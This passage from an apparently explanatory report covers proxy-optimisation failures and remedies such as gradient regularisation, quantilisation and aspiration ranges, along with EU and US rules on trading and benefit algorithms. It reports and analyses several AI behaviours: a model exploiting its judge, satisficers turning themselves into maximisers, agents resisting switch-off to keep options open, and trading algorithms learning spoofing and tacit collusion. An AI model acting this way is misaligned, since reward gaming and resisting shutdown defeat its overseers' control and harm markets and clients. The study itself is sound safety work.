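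*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. It proposes instead penalising steepness, meaning how sharply a policy's score changes when the policy changes slightly. If the score is very sensitive to such changes, a high score may depend on a quirk of the proxy, such as a judge's preference for wrong answers in a certain format. The method outperformed the KL penalty in several language-model experiments, and in one it kept a small model from exploiting its judge on maths problems. It may not help with an error that affects a wide range of similar answers. A fund could apply the same idea to a back-test by rejecting any strategy whose profit disappears when its settings change slightly.

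### Measuring how much search a score can support

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested simulated robots that started from a policy copied from recorded behaviour. At each step, the program generated 256 variations on the policy's plan and scored them with a reward model trained on choices between pairs of recorded movements. The robot then followed a weighted average of the variations. Harder search gave more weight to the plans with the highest scores. The table shows performance on the true objective.

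| Task and source of scores | Copied policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd workers' choices | 412 | 480 | 262 |
| Running, true reward | 412 | 884 | 980 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated choices | 898 | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 simulated choices | 898 | 899 | 948 |

Hard search helped the running robot when it used the true reward, so the robot's poor result with the crowd workers' choices came from the reward model's scores. More data made hard search safe for the drawer task but not for sliding a plate, where it cut performance from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 choices. When one of the researchers supplied 300 choices for the drawer task, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, while harder search never opened it. Across the experiments, the reward models agreed with 75% to 97% of the choices held back for testing, so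 an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of these failures.

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how much gain a program can guarantee. Let $w_i$ be the factor by which the program raises or lowers the weight on plan $i$, compared with choosing at random among $N$ plans, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scoring errors across those plans. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \text{predicted gain}-\sigma\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}$$

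If the program chooses at random from the best fraction $q$ of the plans, each of those plans has weight $1/q$ and the rest have weight zero, so the square root equals $\sqrt{1/q-1}$. The next table is in standard deviations of the score and assumes that scores and errors are normally distributed, with errors half as variable as scores.

| Program chooses from | Predicted gain | Largest possible loss from errors | Guaranteed gain |
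|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best quarter | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best tenth | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Single best of 256 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

The last row describes an extreme case in which almost all the error falls on the one plan the program picks. A designer who knows only the size of the errors can't rule this case out. Once the errors vary as much as the scores do, no amount of search guarantees a gain.

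To use this result, the researchers estimated $\sigma$ from 100 ranked pairs of the program's own plans and set the strength of the search to match. This was the safest method they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks it kept only 86% to 94% of the copied policy's performance, so not searching would have been better. The guarantee is relative to the average of the program's random variations, and these can be worse than the original plan. The method also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person ranking the pairs. Collecting new choices between plans that the program had produced helped most.

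### Quantilisation

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a firmer limit called quantilisation. Each action has a probability $p(a)$ taken from a trusted source, such as a record of what human traders do. A quantiliser ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their probabilities add up to $q$. It then picks one of these at random in proportion to $p(a)$, so each has a probability of $p(a)/q$ of being picked.

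Let $c(a)\ge0$ be any harm that the score leaves out. Since the quantiliser's probabilities $Q(a)$ never exceed $p(a)/q$,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the source's, or ten times for $q=0.1$. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. In the earlier example, where the trusted policy took a harmful action once in 1,000 times, this quantiliser would take it at most 1% of the time, however badly the proxy overrated it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, adds that quantilisation is the best strategy with this guarantee. It gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, so no other strategy within the limit can have a higher average score.

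The charity's list of projects, with its rare typing errors, shows how to choose $q$. The table gives the results for a very long list in which every project is equally likely under the source.

| Program chooses at random from | Chance of picking a typing error | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 0.1% | 50.0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 67.4 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 74.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 50.0 |

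Picking from the top 1% does much better than maximising, which always picks a typing error on a list this long. But a designer who doesn't know how common the errors are could easily set $q$ too small.

The guarantee is also weak when the source is risky. Suppose one human order in 10,000 disrupts the market, at a cost of 5 million dollars to other people. The average harm is 500 dollars an order, and a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ can raise it to at most 5,000 dollars. If one order in 100 is disruptive, the limit is 500,000 dollars an order, which few brokerage clients or regulators would accept. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted sources are supposed to come from. For allocation, a record of past decisions may contain the unfairness the designer wants to remove.

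Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose human traders make a large purchase one time in ten, independently of their earlier choices. The chance that they make ten in a row is one in ten billion. If large purchases score best, a program that quantilises each decision at $q=0.1$ makes all ten every time. This does little damage if each purchase causes a small, separate harm, but a great deal if the purchases cause harm together, for example by driving up a price. Quantilising complete daily schedules keeps the factor-of-ten limit for the whole day, but it requires a trusted source of complete schedules.

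The proof also assumes that whatever the score leaves out is harmful. Suppose half of all human orders have a hidden benefit of 1,000 dollars and half have a hidden cost of 1,000. These effects cancel out on average across the source, but the top tenth by score could consist entirely of costly orders. Ryan Carey's 2019 post *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the source gives any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, the designer may do better to maximise and accept losses up to that limit. Quantilisation is best between these cases, when hidden effects are only harmful and the source rarely causes them.

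Limits of this kind restrain good plans as well as bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, predicts that weaker optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead a program plans as more promising. In training, the program learns only from results within a short horizon and from an overseer's approval, which guides it towards actions with good long-term effects. This would discourage a trading program from buying now to push up the price and selling later. But a program selling a large block has to plan over the whole day, so the designer would need an overseer who could judge each step of the sale.

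### Whether satisficing is a remedy

A satisficing threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans, though a satisficing program seems safer because it can stop before it reaches one. A program that has fallen behind its target may take large risks to catch up. If the threshold applies to the average result, even a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain can meet it.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a further objection. If a satisficing program can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is a simple way to reach its threshold, because a maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. The threshold gives the program no reason to avoid this.

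A reader's example shows that a satisficer may even need to become a maximiser to reach its threshold. Suppose a program must reach an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. It enters a game in which a coin toss gives it either 8 paperclips or a choice between accepting 9 and refusing them to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse, which raises the expected total to 9, so the program has to become a maximiser before the toss.

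Another reader objected that the threshold should be part of the utility function. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, both programs have an expected value of 8.5 and there is no longer a reason to change. Armstrong replied that such a program is already a maximiser with a capped utility. The cap removes the incentive to make endless paperclips, but the program may still take extreme measures to make sure it has nine.

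Armstrong assumes that the program can change its own code or build another program. Few trading programs should be able to change their own code, but a broker's program might reach its target by passing the order to another firm's maximising algorithm. The designer can explicitly forbid this. MIRI notes that a quantiliser is unlikely to delegate like this if its trusted source hardly ever does.

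Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many decision rules besides maximising tend to keep options open. In one of their examples, a video-game character can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser survives in four of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

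They proved that if one set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of another, these rules favour the larger set under at least $n$ times as many assignments of value as favour the smaller. The result also covers programs that minimise their score. A trading program that keeps its money and market access can reach more outcomes than one that is switched off, so satisficing doesn't remove this reason to resist being switched off. But the theorem counts every assignment of value equally, while designers choose objectives for particular purposes. For quantilisers, it also assumes that every option is equally likely under the source, so it doesn't cover a source of cautious human behaviour that rarely includes such resistance.

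### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program whose target has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The designer specifies a range for the expected total of each measure, or a set of acceptable combinations. One example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. The program could no longer easily meet the target by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser could overshoot it.

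At each step, the program picks one candidate action freely and picks others that would pull the expected totals back towards the target. It then chooses among them at random, giving the free choice as much probability as the target allows, and calculates a new target for the next step. Suppose a program should spend between 90 and 110 dollars on average. If its free choice would lead to spending 130 dollars and a counteracting action would lead to spending 70, it can make the free choice two-thirds of the time, for an average of 110.

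In this example, average spending is always within the range, but actual spending never is. The designer can reduce this problem by making the program favour actions with less variable results. Dima and colleagues suggest also using the freedom in each choice for safety, such as by favouring actions close to a trusted policy or avoiding states from which events could become very unpredictable. They warn against maximising any of these safety measures, since that could bring back the original problem.

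The proof that the program meets its target assumes that the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the program is given the probability of every result. A share sale with a deadline can satisfy the first two conditions, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of market moves. In an allocation program, the upper limit would also need to be justified. Capping spending makes sense, but capping the years of life gained from donated livers would be hard to defend.

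### Which remedy fits which failure

*Embedded Agency* suggests that different proxy failures tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger: first lucky estimates, then measures that a program can raise without producing the intended good, then failures at extreme values, and finally deliberate manipulation. A designer who gives a program more computing power or freedom may therefore need remedies from further down this table.

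| How the proxy fails | Remedy to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The highest estimate is partly luck | Shrink estimates according to their reliability | Rare, enormous errors stay at the top |
| It leaves out a harm that the designer can name | A constraint, such as a position limit or minimum share | The program may find a substitute |
| It leaves out harms that nobody has named | Quantilise complete plans from a trusted source | The source may often cause the same harms |
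| It becomes less accurate as the program learns | Stop early, or collect new judgements of the program's own plans | Stopping too soon loses useful gains |
| A few options have extreme errors | Quantilise, and check the highest-scoring options | Too small a $q$ selects mostly errors |
| The program can move the measure over several steps | Shorten the planning horizon and forbid known tricks | Some useful plans also need many steps |
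| People change their behaviour to score well | Use facts that are costly to fake, and audit again after launch | A limit on the program doesn't restrain the people it scores |

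## What law and supervisors require of the objective

Most of the remedies in the last section are up to the designer, but the law requires some of them. A rule can govern the objective, the program's conduct or the outcome for other people, and it can require the best result or an adequate one. Financial rules mostly govern conduct and let the firm choose its own objective. Rules on public benefits come closer to governing the objective, though they seldom specify it.

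### Best execution in the EU and the United States

Article 27 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires brokers to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for their clients, considering price, costs, speed, the likelihood of completing the trade and anything else relevant to the order. In the United States, Rule 5310 of FINRA, which oversees brokers, requires "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the client's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions.

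Both rules combine a maximising target with a limit on effort. The EU rule is nearer to maximising because it requires more effort. Its predecessor required only "all reasonable steps", while the current rule requires "all sufficient steps", which ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has said is a stricter standard. ESMA also accepts that a firm won't get the best possible result on every order, as long as the firm checks that its methods work and corrects them when they don't.

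Neither rule forbids a stopping threshold. The program that sold a bond to the first dealer quoting at least 99.60 could satisfy both, because asking more dealers would have cost the client more than it gained. A threshold of 99.00 left the client 18 cents worse off on average, so a broker with enough data to calculate the better threshold would struggle to justify using 99.00.

For retail clients, the EU rule defines the result as the price adjusted for all the costs of the trade. Suppose one exchange pays a seller 50.00 dollars for a share and charges 3 cents, while another pays 49.99 and charges 1 cent. The client receives 49.97 after costs on the first exchange and 49.98 on the second, so a program that maximises the quoted price chooses the first exchange and leaves the client 1 cent worse off. Professional clients may care more about speed or price impact. A client can replace the objective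 with a specific instruction, such as matching the day's average price.

EU firms must write an execution policy, monitor how well it works and review it at least once a year. They must also tell clients how much importance they give to each factor, or how they decide this. Of these trading rules, this comes closest to requiring firms to disclose weights, but a description in words is enough, so a broker needn't publish its value of $\lambda$. If a client or regulator asks, the firm must show that it followed the policy.

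At least once a quarter, a US broker that doesn't review every order must compare the quality of its trades with what other markets offer, by security and type of order. If another market does better, the broker has to change where it sends orders or justify staying. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a more detailed rule of its own in 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025.

The two systems also differ on what a broker's program may be rewarded for. EU law bans brokers from accepting payments from trading firms for sending them retail clients' orders, and the last national exemptions expired on 30 June 2026. US brokers may accept such payments if they disclose them, but accepting them doesn't justify a worse result for the client.

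### Market abuse when nobody intended it

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price. It explicitly covers algorithmic trading. A regulator can fine a firm without proving that anyone meant to mislead, though intent matters for the criminal offence, which is set out in separate EU law.

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders because prices keep moving, so a high cancellation rate doesn't prove an offence.

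Prosecutors have therefore looked for evidence of intent in what traders asked their programmers to build. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US spoofing ban, used software that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The US government also charged Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for a trader convicted of spoofing. A judge acquitted him of conspiracy in 2019, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

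A learned strategy may leave no such evidence. In David Byrd's experiment, a trading algorithm rewarded only for profit learned to spoof on its own. Its designer could truthfully say that nobody had asked for fake orders. Under the EU rule, the false signals would still be a breach. Under the US ban, a prosecutor would need to prove that a person had intent, such as a manager who saw the fake orders in a test report and launched the program anyway. Acting on test results can therefore protect a firm, since ignoring them could be used as evidence against it.

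*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was a Singapore contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known and expected, reasoning that the program would do only what it had been written to do. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a program whose trading rules come from training.

Tacit collusion is even harder to challenge legally, because competition law in the EU and the US generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms. The simulated traders that learned to restrain their trading had neither.

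### Testing, switching off and taking responsibility

EU rules on algorithmic trading require a firm to test a program before launching or substantially updating it. The firm must check that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. It must test the program outside the live market, then launch it with preset limits on orders and positions. Each year, the firm must repeat its stress tests with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

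The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Staff have to monitor trading in real time, and automatic alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. These duties would apply equally to a program that maximises profit and one that stops at a threshold.

In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. Knight Capital showed the need for such checks in August 2012, when a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. A better objective wouldn't have prevented the loss, because the program was no longer doing what its designers intended.

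A firm that uses a learned strategy is responsible for it. EU rules expressly extend this responsibility to software that a firm buys or outsources, and they require a person chosen by senior management to authorise each launch and substantial update. US brokers must register the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms, and the chief executive must certify the market access controls every year. These rules suit programs that change through occasional releases. If a program keeps learning while it trades, its behaviour can change substantially without anyone approving an update, so a cautious firm would freeze the program between approved versions.

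### What officials said in 2026

In April, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations, including tests for herding.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank saying that existing rules were enough.

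The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether agents' objective functions might include public policy goals, and whether markets need a switch that limits or stops trading everywhere when faulty models cause a meltdown.

A public goal in a private objective could take the form

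$$\text{reward}=\text{profit}-\mu\times\text{estimated harm to the market}$$

Someone would have to estimate the harm and choose $\mu$. A market-wide switch is a constraint that doesn't depend on either number, but it acts only once trouble has begun.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups. It connects this mainly with cyber and operational risks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information. These warnings don't yet oblige a firm to change its objective.

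The CFTC held a public forum on trading agents on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes an agenda covering whether and how current rules apply when an agent trades for somebody, with no new rule proposed. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), also from EconoTimes, reports that Selig asked whether the agent's developer would have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. Selig thought agents could give small traders better tools for managing risk, but warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike.

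Selig promised a "grounded" approach and invited industry comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. On 3 December the CFTC proposed stronger protections for retail traders. Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to growth in retail trading, not to trading agents.

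### Benefits and essential services under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and setting priorities for emergency services. Trading is not on the list. The Act probably doesn't cover a points formula that officials wrote entirely by hand, even if it is used to decide eligibility for public benefits, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

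The duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ban on some kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It forbids, for example, cutting someone's benefits because of unrelated behaviour if a program has scored them on that behaviour over time.

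Of the rules covered here, the AI Act most directly requires an objective to be documented. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must record "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters and the reasons for its main design choices. Separately, the provider must state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. If a European authority used an algorithm like the one that ranked American patients by predicted cost, the provider would have to record that the algorithm used predicted cost as a proxy for need.

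The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it to regulators on request, but doesn't have to publish it. A public register contains only a short description of the system's data and logic. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision about them.

The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable" and to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These requirements set a standard of adequacy, so providers don't have to use the best available objective. The Act also leaves open whether a benefits program should rank people by need or by how much they would gain.

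EU data protection law already gives people some access to the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman, whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. The court said that sending her a complex formula would not be enough, so disclosing only the weights may satisfy an auditor but not the person scored. The court said that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

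### High-impact uses in the US government

Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It calls an AI use "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, and it presumes that deciding requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop those uses, unless they obtained a waiver.

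The practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit and consider whether the data suit that purpose, but it doesn't have to give the objective's formula or weights. If an agency can't see a supplier's code, model or data, it must test the system another way, for example by querying it and observing the answers. An agency can therefore comply without knowing what the system maximises.

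The memorandum binds federal agencies, not private hospitals. A 2024 federal rule requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for those inputs would have missed the cost-predicting algorithm, which didn't use race. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply to it.

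The rule for organ allocation is much more specific and governs the objective directly. Federal regulations require the transplant network's policies to seek the "best use" of donated organs, avoid futile transplants and promote patients' access to transplants. This sounds like maximising, but the regulations don't weight the aims, so the network had to choose the points in its lung score. The network must also let the public comment on proposed policies.

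| Rule | What it mainly governs | Standard | Must anyone disclose or justify the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU best execution | Result for the client and how the firm seeks it | Best possible result, with sufficient effort | Importance of factors, to clients |
| US best execution | The same | Most favourable price, with reasonable diligence | No, but the firm must justify keeping a worse market |
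| EU market abuse | Conduct and its effects | Ban | No |
| US spoofing ban | Conduct and intent | Ban | No, but design records can be evidence |
| EU algorithm testing | Conduct | Adequate controls | Nature of the strategy, if the regulator asks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Design, documentation and risk | Acceptable risk | Yes, in a file for regulators |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and use | Minimum practices | Purpose and expected benefit only |
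| US organ rules | The objective | Best use, alongside other aims | Yes, through public policy-making |

### Inspecting objectives or only results

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have let officials see trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The firms replied that a leak could destroy the value of their strategies. The CFTC added safeguards in 2016 and abandoned the plan in 2020. The rules it adopted instead require exchanges to prevent and manage disruption.

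One argument for having regulators inspect objectives is that results reveal some harms too late. If a market crisis comes once a decade, ten years of trading records contain about one relevant test. An objective may take only a few minutes to read, and a reader can spot a bonus for frequent trading or a target of predicted medical cost before anyone is harmed. There is also a democratic argument in public services, because the weight given to a child's claim to an organ is a value judgement that patients can't challenge unless they know what it is.

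Supporters of judging only results can reply that reading a program's written objective is a poor way to find out what it has learned. The trading programs that learned to retaliate against each other were rewarded only for their own profit, as an ordinary competitive trader would be, so a regulator who approved that objective might give the public false confidence. Disclosure can also cause harm. Colombian officials used their knowledge of the poverty formula to change people's scores, and trading firms that could see a successful rival's objective might copy it, making their programs more likely to sell at the same time. Rules about results also remain usable when the technology changes.

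The case for inspecting the objective is stronger for public allocation than for trading. A public body chooses its objective on other people's behalf, and those people usually can't go to a competitor. It should publish its aims and the weight given to each, but withhold details that would make cheating easy. For trading, confidential access on request is enough, and regulators would learn more by testing what a program does. Tran and Yu, for example, could tell their two trained pricing programs apart only by forcing a rival to cut its price.

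### An approval file for an objective

A file like this lets someone outside the design team check the choices. In the table, "EU high-risk" means systems that the AI Act's duties cover from December 2027, and "US federal" means high-impact uses under M-25-21.

| What the file should contain | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|
| The good that the program serves | Purpose required for EU high-risk and US federal uses; not for trading |
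| The people whose results count, and those left out | Partly, through EU and US impact assessments; not for trading |
| The exact formula, including weights, risk aversion and any threshold | EU high-risk: what the system optimises and the relevance of its parameters. EU brokers: importance of execution factors. Otherwise no |
| Why the proxy should track the good | EU high-risk: assumptions about the data. US federal: suitability of the data. Not for trading |
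| Why the program may stop at good enough when it could do better | No specific duty, though best execution requires brokers to defend their search |
| Actions that the program may never take, and its hard limits | Yes for trading limits; the full list is good practice |
| Results of tests before launch | Yes for EU trading algorithms, EU high-risk and US federal uses |
| A comparison of outcomes for groups with the same score | No specific duty, though EU high-risk providers must check their data for bias |
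| A simulation with rival programs that learn | No specific duty, though EU firms must test for disorderly trading |
| The person who approved the launch | Yes for EU trading algorithms; good practice elsewhere |
| Who can stop the program, and how | Yes for EU trading algorithms and EU high-risk systems; good practice elsewhere |
| How people can get an explanation or appeal | Explanation: EU high-risk. Appeal: US federal. Not for trading |
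| Dates for review, and changes that require a new test | Regular review required for trading; monitoring required for EU high-risk and US federal uses |
| The version of each law relied on, with its start date | No |
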